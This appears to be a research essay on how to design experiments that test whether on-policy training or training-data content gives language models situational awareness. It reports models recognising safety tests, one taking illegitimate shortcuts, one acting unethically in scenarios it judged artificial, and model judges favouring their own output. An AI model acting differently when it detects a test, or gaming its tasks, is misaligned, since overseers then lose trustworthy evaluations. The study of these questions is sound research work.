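# Designing controlled experiments to test whether on-policy training causes situational awareness

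## Background: situational awareness and the stages of training

Situational awareness is a large language model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A model that correctly reports being a neural network has a little of it. So does a model that works out, partway through a conversation with a customer, that the conversation is probably a safety test. Researchers have not settled where this knowledge comes from. It may come from on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced, usually after a person or program has scored them. Or the model may have learned it from text, since training data contain many descriptions of language models, how companies build them and how researchers test them.

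### Three parts of situational awareness

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) defined situational awareness in a way that later papers still build on. Under their definition, a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, and it can recognise which of those stages it is in. Its knowledge must also be *self-locating*, a term from analytic philosophy. They illustrate the term with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a severe illness. He knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

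In an appendix they turn this into behaviour that one could check. A model M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether the proposition is true. It recognises its stage if, for any input x from its training or test distribution, it knows "x comes from training" exactly when that is so. Self-location becomes a conditional:

knows_M( argmax_y R_M(y|x) = ŷ ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

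Here R_M(y|x) is the reward M gets for output y on input x, so the condition is that M produces the best-scoring output whenever it knows which one that is. (This is an odd test of self-location, since a model could know which answer scores best and still give another. Berglund and colleagues don't claim that the formalisation is a particularly good one.)

Laine and colleagues (2024), who built a benchmark called the Situational Awareness Dataset, give action the same weight as knowledge in their definition of situational awareness. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the definition includes self-knowledge, recognition of contexts such as testing and deployment, and the ability to act rationally on both. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) lists much the same elements and reports that the benchmark has over 13,000 questions.

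Between them the two definitions yield three parts worth keeping separate:

1. Facts about AI systems, for instance that companies test models for dangerous behaviour before release.
2. The step from "such models" to "I am such a model".
3. Recognition of the current circumstance: whether this prompt belongs to training, to a test or to real use.

Acting on the knowledge is more the way any of these parts shows up in behaviour than a fourth part. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) treat situational awareness as a skill of this kind, which ranges from basic to advanced and which researchers can test through behaviour. They warn against confusing it with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word.

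A model can have one component of situational awareness without the others. Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness and lacked both stage recognition and self-location, even though their training data included plenty of text about machine learning. Conversely, a model can recognise a public benchmark question because it memorised the question, without using any knowledge about itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the studies that report situational awareness, and rates the evidence as conflicted. Benchmark designers have begun to score the components separately. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, place "stage judgement" under situational awareness and a model's recognition of its own writing under self-awareness,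 while *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses a finer division, with five levels.

Two recent measurements illustrate different parts of situational awareness: recognising one's circumstances and using that knowledge. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of six models on a safety test and on comparable real coding sessions. In their written reasoning, the models stated that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Nobody had told them they were being tested, so this measures recognition. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) instead added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut from 34% to 7%, but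 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from a forum post about a couple of days' work and is presented there as tentative. If it holds up, the two versions differ in how they use knowledge of their circumstances, since the prompt gave that knowledge to both.

### Who writes the text at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages that differ in who or what wrote the text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

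In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources and academic PDFs. People wrote most text of this kind, though Berglund and colleagues already expected it to include output from other language models. The next stage, "midtraining", adds 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (reasoning written out before an answer) in this mix. The resulting base model has therefore seen text in the style of an AI assistant before anyone trains it to be one.

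In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the roughly 2.3 million answers for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think. The prompts include 290 about Olmo's identity. The team also filtered out answers that mentioned other model developers and, before training the 32-billion-parameter model, removed answers in which the speaker claimed to be another model. So SFT changes both who wrote the training text and what information it contains about the speaker.

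Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, the DPO data covers 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B generated every preferred answer, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. The identity filter covered only the preferred answers, so another developer's name can still occur in the rejected answers, which the model learns to avoid.

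Only in reinforcement learning does Olmo 3 Think train on its own writing. Given about 100,000 prompts, the model produces a group of answers to each. For mathematics and code a program checks the answers, which is why the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR); for open-ended chat another language model scores them. Each answer i then receives an advantage

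A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and G the size of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The model wrote the answers, but people and other models supplied the prompts and the scoring. In the older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a model of human preferences.

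The order of the training stages isn't fixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces three lineages, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, from the same Olmo 3 base model. Instruct starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and adds training on answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

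### On-policy and off-policy

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the model with its current weights. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy learning, which uses outputs sampled from the current model, from off-policy learning, which uses outputs from any other source.

Suppose a developer wants to train model A on the question "Why does ice float?" In on-policy training, A answers, a grader scores the answer, and the developer updates A using the score. In off-policy training, the developer gives the question to model B and trains A on B's answer. If π_A(y|x) is the probability that A gives answer y to question x, then on-policy training samples y from π_A, while off-policy training takes y from π_B or a human author. B's answer may be better than anything A would produce, and it may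 contain phrases that A would almost never use or facts unrelated to ice. If the question is "Who are you?" and another company developed B, then an accurate answer from B would train A to name the wrong developer.

The labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't correspond exactly to the names of the stages. SFT is usually off-policy, but it can be on-policy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) samples eight answers per question from the current model, trains on the correct ones that are short enough, and then samples again. DPO can also be either, depending on who wrote the pairs. Online versus offline is a separate distinction, based on whether the data keep arriving or are a fixed set. For example, training A on a steady supply of new answers from B would be online but still off-policy.

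A model's own old answers fall on the border between on-policy and off-policy data. Zhao and colleagues count replayed outputs of earlier versions as off-policy. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning runs often update on answers from slightly out-of-date weights, and researchers conventionally still call this on-policy. These runs correct for the lag. The Olmo 3 objective, for example, weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones.

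### Two hypotheses, and why before-and-after tests can't separate them

The feedback hypothesis is that training a model on its own outputs and their consequences causes more situational awareness than training it on the same information in other data. The data-content hypothesis is that situational awareness comes from the content of the training data, whether or not the model wrote it.

Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning can't distinguish the feedback hypothesis from the data-content hypothesis, because too much else changes between the two tests. Between the DPO and RLVR versions of Olmo 3 Think, the author of the text changes, but so do the prompts, the training objective and the total amount of training. A higher score after reinforcement learning would fit the feedback hypothesis, but it would fit the data-content hypothesis equally well if reinforcement learning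 merely made the model better at using what it had read in pretraining. An unchanged score would also be inconclusive, since SFT might already have raised it close to the test's maximum.

Earlier stages also affect the results of later ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes, in studying values, that a single sequence of stages cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from previous ones. The study therefore trained models along five different paths, including SFT then DPO then reinforcement learning, and the same with the last two swapped. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares stages along a single path. On a task of recalling information from the prompt, OLMo-2-7B's failures fell from 194 in 400 at the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The paper calls such comparisons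 observational contrasts that do not isolate any one training objective, so the drop after SFT does not establish that SFT created the ability.

An experiment can isolate a cause by comparing two or more *arms*, which are training conditions that the researcher sets up. In an *ablation*, one arm lacks a single ingredient. The arms are *matched* to the extent that everything else is equal, including the starting model, the amount of data and the number of updates.

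In a small ablation, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. A control arm got the same data without the Pangolin descriptions. Both arms then went through reinforcement learning on English prompts that asked how Pangolin would review a film. The reward was a sentiment score between 0 and 1, plus 10 if the answer was in German. The arm with the descriptions was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and reached a reward of about 9.2. The control arm never earned the German bonus in 50 runs and levelled off at 0.94. The descriptions can explain this gap, but on-policy training can't, because both arms learned from their own outputs. However, no arm used answers written by someone else in the reinforcement learning stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback had an effect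 of its own. The control arm also had slightly less text (the data differed by under 10%). Replacing the missing descriptions with unrelated text of the same length would have removed this difference.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, instead varied which model wrote the training data. It trained EuroLLM-9B on preference data from EuroLLM-9B itself, then repeated the whole pipeline with data from a smaller model, aya-3B, and kept everything else fixed. With its own data, EuroLLM-9B won in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's data, gains over the baseline never passed 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the data rather than to data quality. That conclusion seems premature for present purposes because aya-3B also wrote different answers, so either the author or the content could explain the gap. The outcome measured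 was task performance, and situational awareness might respond differently.

Which hypothesis is correct matters in practice because situational awareness can spoil safety tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if models recognise an evaluation and act on it, their results may no longer predict behaviour in deployment. If the data-content hypothesis is correct, filtering documents about AI testing out of the training data should reduce this recognition, even if reinforcement learning is unchanged. Under the feedback hypothesis, a model trained on filtered data would still acquire some of the ability, so the developer would also have to alter the training method, perhaps by replacing the model's own answers with another model's. That would lower performance somewhat if results like *CroCo*'s carry over. Filtering could also be effective at limiting what a model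 knows about AI systems but much less effective at preventing it from recognising a test in progress.

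## Why a feedback loop might matter, and why it might not

The feedback hypothesis starts from the simulator view of pretraining, which the writer Janus set out in 2022. On this view, a base model can continue text in the voice of any character in its training data but has no identity of its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Pretraining text is fixed, so the model's outputs can't change what comes next, and training doesn't reward the model for tracking the consequences of its outputs or recognising them as its own. Post-training then picks out one character, the AI assistant. The open question is what could turn a model that plays this character into one that knows it is the AI assistant being described.

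### The argument from active inference

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, answer with a theory from neuroscience called active inference. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and tries to keep the error small, either by changing the prediction or by acting so that the prediction comes true. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, and isn't, can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. (The theory isn't settled. Kulveit told Filan, in the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that neuroscientists mostly accept the part about predicting inputs, while the claim that the same machinery guides action is more controversial.)

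Applied to language models, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining is a kind of perception, in which text takes the place of sensations and the model adjusts its weights to predict it better.
2. A deployed model's outputs are actions. People publish them, carry out the plans in them and feed them to other software, all of which changes the text that exists in the world.
3. The model barely perceives these effects. In 2023 developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what earlier models had done reached the new training data.
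4. A system that only watches has no need to represent itself, since it causes nothing that it observes. A system whose actions change its inputs has to account for where those changes come from.
5. Therefore, tightening the loop from action back to training should make models more self-aware.

In an earlier forum post on the same ideas, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) call the claim that outputs are actions "borderline obvious" and are moderately confident that the loop will close. They are least confident about the consequences for self-awareness, which they label speculative, but the feedback hypothesis depends most on this step.

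They support that step with a thought experiment in which you receive the feeds of dozens of security cameras instead of your normal senses, and you want to know which of the people on the screens is you. Knowing your hair colour would help, but other people may share it. Waving your hand is a much better method, because only one figure on the screens will wave when you decide to.

Waving lets you pick yourself out on the screens because you know, without looking at them, that you sent the command to wave. A language model may have no equivalent knowledge. Its outputs go into the same stream of text as everyone else's, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that the model has nothing to mark them as its own. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people stop distinguishing their own actions from outside influences. Closing the loop would then help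 only if the model could also recognise its own text, and the argument doesn't establish that it can.

One of Filan's two other objections was that you could also find yourself on the cameras without acting, by looking for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that such methods exist but thought them slower and less reliable. That concedes quite a lot to data-content theorists, who need only show that inference from descriptions works, and a model trained on trillions of tokens of text has enough data to use a slow method.

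Filan's other objection was that language models already have a closed loop, because each token a model generates goes into its context and affects the next one. Kulveit accepted this too, but compared the loop to a short-term memory that never gets stored, because it doesn't change the weights. He also guessed, calling the idea super speculative, that if a model learns its deep picture of cause and effect without a loop, that picture will be hard to correct at the end of training. If he is right, the same feedback should have a larger effect in pretraining than in a short final stage of reinforcement learning.

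### Three ways to close the loop

For Kulveit and colleagues, a loop is tighter if it runs on a shorter timescale, if successive models share more of their weights, and if interactions make up more of the training data. They foresaw three routes by which a model's behaviour after release could feed back into training. From loosest to tightest:

- **Web text.** People publish a model's outputs online, and the next model trains on them. This is now ordinary practice, though more by default than by design, since anyone who trains on recent web pages will pick up AI-written text unless they filter it out.
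- **User conversations.** The developer fine-tunes later versions of a model on its conversations with users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms allow this unless the user opts out, but neither company publishes how much of its training data comes from this source.
- **Continuous learning.** The model's weights change all the time in response to its outputs and users' reactions. This hasn't become ordinary practice for general-purpose models, which developers still release as numbered versions with fixed weights.

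Reinforcement learning, the main form of on-policy training, isn't on this list. Kulveit and colleagues count it as only a minimal version of the loop, along with web search and learning within a single prompt, because what the model does after release still doesn't affect its training. An experiment on reinforcement learning therefore tests the feedback hypothesis but only part of the argument behind it. If on-policy training had no effect, a defender of active inference could still expect one from continuous learning.

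### What text alone could do

The data-content hypothesis doesn't require a feedback loop, because it says that a model learns general facts about AI systems from text and then applies them to itself. *The Reasoning Trap* gives an example of such an inference: systems trained with RLHF produce outputs that match human preferences; I consistently produce such outputs; so I was probably trained with RLHF. The paper mistakenly calls this modus ponens, because the conclusion follows only if few other things would produce the same outputs. The inference is still reasonable as a guess at the best explanation. The model can't have learned the second premise from a paper about other systems, because that premise is about its own behaviour. But it could get the premise from its earlier replies in the same conversation, so on-policy training isn't necessary.

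Berglund and colleagues also ask whether situational awareness could emerge entirely in pretraining. This could happen only if knowing that it is a language model helped the model predict text, or came along with something else that did. In an appendix they describe as speculative, they look for cases where it would help. Suppose a developer removes any document that shares a run of 2,000 tokens with an earlier one, and the code for this filter is in the training data. If the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must differ from the earlier document's, or the filter would have removed the current document. A model could exploit this by recognising that the filter applies to the text it is predicting. Pfau's forum post *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (2023) builds a scenario around deduplication to show that awareness could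 arise from next-token prediction, without any training on dialogue.

This case isn't conclusive. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn the same pattern from many examples without understanding the filter. They also suggest that self-knowledge might arise without improving prediction, because it makes the model's picture of the world simpler. For instance, knowing that it is a language model would explain why its training text comes mostly from American websites of the 2020s, which is a strange sample of everything people have written.

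However, the data-content hypothesis doesn't require pretraining alone to produce situational awareness. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model directly that it is a language model, as with the 290 prompts about Olmo's identity in the Olmo 3 data. Once a model has learned "I am Olmo, a language model", everything it has read about language models could be relevant to itself. People or other models can write all of this training text.

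### Reward as a third explanation

Ngo and colleagues give a different reason to expect situational awareness from reinforcement learning. They argue that models will use information about themselves because doing so earns more reward on many tasks. For example, a model gives better-calibrated answers if it knows what it knows. It follows requests better if it understands what people want from machine learning systems and how such systems commonly fail. It also chooses better between courses of action if it knows which ones it can carry out.

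In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra describes how this might look in an advanced model. The model infers from its training data that crowd workers probably compare its answers, works out what they expect an AI to say, and uses this to score higher.

Under this reward-selection explanation, as under the data-content hypothesis, the information can come from text, but reward determines whether the model uses it. The explanation differs from the feedback hypothesis on why on-policy training matters. Suppose a developer samples answers from model B, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains model A on them. If reasoning about the grader helped B score well, A will learn that reasoning without seeing the consequences of its own outputs. Rewards unrelated to self-knowledge shouldn't increase it, even if A wrote every answer. For example, knowing that it is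 a language model doesn't help a model solve an integral, though knowing that an automatic test will check its work might help a coding model.

The two explanations overlap. People want the same things from AI systems whichever model is being trained, but A's knowledge and abilities are specific to A. If A were trained on B's high-scoring answers, it would learn B's limits rather than its own. Reward would therefore work properly for this kind of self-knowledge only when applied to A's own attempts.

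A 2026 forum post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that post-training pushes models to represent what users expect of them, and that this explains why models from different companies all show evaluation awareness. In its main example, from tests by Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway, including in about 25% of the cases it interpreted as evaluations. This fits less well with the reward-selection explanation, in which reward selects for recognising tests because recognition helps a model pass them. The behaviour would be less surprising if the training tasks had rewarded solving puzzles and the model treated the scenario as another puzzle.

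### Four parts of the loop

A feedback loop has several parts that an experimenter could change. For example, a coding model might write a function, run it, get an error message, fix the bug and earn a reward when the tests pass.

- **Author:** the model's own code could be in the training data, or another model's.
- **Refresh:** the developer could collect new attempts as the weights change, or keep using attempts from the start of training.
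- **Environment responses:** the error message could be in the data or missing from it.
- **Reward:** the update could depend on whether the tests passed, or ignore it.

These parts are separable, with one important restriction. Write the average update as

g = E_{y∼q} [ w(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, q is the source of the answers y, w is the weight each answer receives, and π_θ is the model with its current weights θ. Now let the model train on its own fresh answers (q = π_θ) with no scoring or filtering, so that w is a constant c. Then

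g = c Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) = c ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = c ∇ 1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the average update is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The model already produces these answers as often as they occur in the data, so it can learn only sampling noise from them. Training on another model's answers would change it. An experiment that compared raw text from these two sources would therefore compare almost no training with a good deal of training. To test whether it matters which model wrote the text, both arms need the same kind of scoring, filtering or environment responses.

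Environment responses matter most for the active-inference argument, which is about predicting the results of one's own actions. Developers who train agents with reinforcement learning commonly exclude these responses from the loss. The model sees an error message, for example, and reacts to it, but the training doesn't directly teach it to predict the message. In the security-camera example, this would be like learning which gestures earn a prize without learning to predict what the screens will show. A fair test of the argument should include an arm that also trains on the responses.

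*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) shows why refresh can matter and how to separate it from reward. Geiping trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, or "experts", to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The correct answer depends on the weights, so it can change during training, and Geiping found that answers changed considerably for most types of question. Training on out-of-date answers would teach a model to guess from the surrounding text, because those answers describe an internal state that no longer exists. He therefore took each correct answer from the same computation he used to train the model, and trained directly towards that answer without reward.

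The models learned to answer many of these questions, but their scores on Laine and colleagues' situational awareness benchmark changed only slightly. They claimed human attributes less often, did slightly better on introspection and were possibly more aware of evaluation. These changes don't clearly show that feedback matters, because the questions contain the phrases "your router" and "your mixture-of-experts network", and this self-descriptive text could by itself make a model less likely to claim a human body.

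Refresh should matter less for facts that don't depend on the weights. "I am a language model" stays true throughout training, but "I usually get this kind of problem wrong" may not. An experiment that tested only facts like the first could easily miss an effect of refresh on facts like the second.

Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that post-training usually trains the model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, which singles out one character no matter who wrote the replies. The experiment should also hold this constant, because an arm that trained on both sides would differ from the others in more than who wrote the replies.

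### A hard case: AI-written text on the web

A new model trained on web pages that an earlier one wrote gets both self-descriptive text and a slow form of feedback. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine GPT learning about the world by overhearing human conversations, which increasingly mention GPT or include its own words. They suggest that it might eventually notice that it is hearing itself.

Published text from an earlier model is off-policy data under both hypotheses' definitions, because a clearly different version of the model wrote it. It is refreshed once per model generation and carries no direct reward, though people choose which outputs to publish. It may include environment responses, such as a reader's reply to a post. The feedback hypothesis would therefore predict at most a weak effect, and only if the new model is similar enough to the old one to recognise its text.

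Kulveit told Filan that models trained on internet text should by default guess that they are ChatGPT, and that many models from other companies do make this mistake. He presented this as a consequence of the slow loop. I think it better supports the data-content hypothesis, because neither those models nor their predecessors wrote ChatGPT's outputs. They apparently applied the most common description of an AI assistant to themselves. The error also shows a limit of learning from descriptions, since a model may learn from them what kind of thing it is without learning which one.

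Separating the two influences requires sorting the text by author and subject. Feedback without self-description could come from a recipe written by an earlier version of the model, and self-description without feedback from a journalist's article about the model. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the recipe could still raise situational awareness, because a model might predict text from similar models more easily by using a form of introspection. Representing the similarity would then be useful to the model. If so, recipes written by model A's predecessor should raise situational awareness more in A than in an unrelated model B. The data-content hypothesis predicts no such difference.

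### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below concern situational awareness after training, with everything except the stated change held equal.

| Change to training | Feedback hypothesis | Data-content hypothesis | Reward-selection explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's own answers with another model's, keeping the information and scoring the same | Lower | No change | Little change, except for knowledge of the model's own abilities |
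| Remove self-descriptive text but keep on-policy training | Lower, but some still develops | Much lower | Lower, unless the model can learn about the grader from reward alone |
| Keep the model's own answers and the environment's responses, but make reward unrelated to self-knowledge | Still rises | No change | No rise |
| Stop refreshing the data as the weights change | Lower, especially for facts that depend on the weights | No change if the information is the same | Little change, unless old attempts misrepresent current abilities |
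| Remove the environment's responses | Lower | Lower only if the responses contained relevant information | Lower only if the responses helped the model earn reward through self-knowledge |
| Add text by an earlier version that never mentions AI | Slightly higher, and only in closely related models | No change | No change without reward |

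## Measurements that tell the two hypotheses apart

Total scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) combine tasks that have little in common, which limits the most direct test of these predictions, comparing the trained models' totals. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the tasks include questions about a model's training data and deployment, recognition of text the model wrote, and instructions that a model can follow only if it knows something about itself. A model could answer many of the factual questions using information from training text about language models, whoever wrote it, so a gain after on-policy training might only reflect better use of that information.

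The gain might also have little to do with situational awareness. SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats this correlation as a reason to doubt what SAD measures. Training that makes a model better at exams would probably raise its SAD score too.

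An unchanged total isn't much more informative, because training can have a large effect on one kind of self-knowledge and barely change the total. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, and its SAD total went from 0.47 to 0.48. But its score on one task, predicting which tokens it would produce, rose from 0.26 to 0.41. A control version of GPT-4o, trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, stayed at 0.26 on that task.

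The two hypotheses are easier to tell apart on tasks whose answers couldn't come from text about AI systems in general. Training on more of that text shouldn't raise scores on these tasks, so a gain from on-policy training would be harder to explain with the data-content hypothesis. If the text could supply the answer, a higher score is only weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

| Measure | Could text about AI in general supply the answer? | What else could raise the score? |
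|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about AI systems | Yes | Better general ability |
| Self-location | Yes, once the model has learned from any text that it is a language model | Imitation of how AI assistants talk |
| Recognition of own text | Only in part, through the reputations of well-known models | Choosing the better text, or the less surprising one |
| Privileged access | No, if the comparison model has the same information | Other differences between the models |
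| Action that depends on the circumstance | It depends on what the model must know in order to act | Reacting to surface features of tests |

### Facts and self-location

Li and colleagues reuse several SAD items in AwarenessBench. In one, the model has to say whether it would be better able to persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. To answer, the model needs to know that it is a language model and that language models have no looks. It can learn both facts from text it didn't write.

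Another item shows a passage and asks whether the model's answer to it would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. Li and colleagues also gave items of this type to 36 people (high-school students, PhD students and engineers). This was the only ability on which the median score of 18 models was higher than the human participants' score. These results call for caution because people can answer such items without access to the inside of a language model. The answers must therefore depend on what tests and ordinary chats look like, which anyone can learn by reading examples of both.

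The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) concludes that frontier models accurately distinguish evaluation from deployment, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* cites work by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed situational-awareness tasks in a constrained environment. Resolving this disagreement would hardly help determine whether feedback or data content causes situational awareness, since models could learn the distinction from text either way.

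Factual questions can still check whether the treatment worked. If a researcher removes self-descriptive text from one arm's training data and the model in that arm answers the questions as well as before, then either the filter missed too much of that text or the model had already learned the facts.

### Recognising one's own text

A model can't learn from general descriptions of AI how it would summarise a particular news story. If it can pick out its own summary, it seems to have information about itself that it didn't get from reading.

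Researchers can look for this without asking the model anything. At each point in a text, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p_v of coming next. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

measures how uncertain the model is. If it gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, H is about 0.17 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If it gives all four 0.25, H is about 1.39. The researcher records H while model A reads its own answer to a question, and again while A reads model B's answer to the same question.

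A lower H on A's own answer could simply mean that A writes plain, predictable prose. To rule this out, the researcher also has B read both answers. Let H_A(b) be A's mean entropy while reading B's answers, and so on. Then

D = ½ [ H_A(b) + H_B(a) − H_A(a) − H_B(b) ]

is positive only if the models are, on average, more certain when reading their own text. If A's prose is equally easy for both readers, H_B(a) and H_A(a) fall by the same amount and D doesn't change. If B is a confident reader of everything, that cancels as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey made the comparison for every pair of five chat models, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text.

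Lower entropy doesn't mean that a model can say which text is its own. Researchers who asked models directly got conflicting answers.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognize their own news summaries when each was paired with one by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy.

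In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write security questions, like a bank's, whose answers should reveal which model was answering. They collected answers from all ten, deleted those that named a model or company, and asked each model to pick out its own. They found no consistent self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't recognise itself would score 50%, so 30% suggests that GPT-3.5 was using some other criterion, and Davidson and colleagues think it was choosing the better answer. The overall pattern was much the same when they asked which answer the model preferred, without mentioning authorship.

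That explanation could cover much of the earlier result too. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models Panickssery and colleagues tested, so if each model simply chose the better summary, GPT-4 would often have chosen its own and the weaker Llama 2 would have chosen its rivals'. But the explanation doesn't account for why GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, even though Llama 2 was a weaker writer than GPT-3.5. The 90% scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence of self-recognition, because ordinary classifiers can also learn which model wrote a text, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves*.

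*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to try to resolve the disagreement. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words but only 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, which should contain more clues. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. They were apparently applying what they had read about other models, as the data-content hypothesis predicts.

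### The perplexity objection

Even a model that does pick out its own text may be responding to something simpler than authorship. A model's own text usually has low *perplexity* for it, meaning that the model finds the words unsurprising. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

where p(x_i | …) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Entropy describes the model's uncertainty before it sees the next token, and perplexity describes how surprising the text turned out to be.) A famous speech that the model has memorised also has low perplexity, and the model didn't write it.

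Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) raised this objection in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of why models rate their own answers too highly. They took pairs of chatbot answers, sorted them by the difference in perplexity, and compared six models' verdicts with those of people. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, all but two models gave similar verdicts whether or not they had written one of the answers. This result concerns preference, so it doesn't prove that recognition works the same way.

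The objection is particularly serious for an experiment on feedback, because on-policy reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which makes its own text less surprising to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite work by Park and colleagues in which a component of two common reinforcement learning algorithms lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. A model trained on its own outputs might therefore do better on a recognition test merely because its writing had become more predictable. The test should use texts by the model and texts by others, matched for perplexity.

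It should be possible to find such texts. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), human-written summaries tended to have lower perplexity for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than its own summaries did. If Ministral identified its own writing by low perplexity, it would often attribute the human summaries to itself and its own summaries to someone else.

Some evidence also suggests that perplexity doesn't fully explain a judge's preference for its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own output. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026)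 reports that judges score identical text differently depending on whether it is labelled as their own or another's, which familiarity can't explain. However, because the experimenter supplies the label, this result doesn't show whether the model could recognise its own text without one.

### Privileged access

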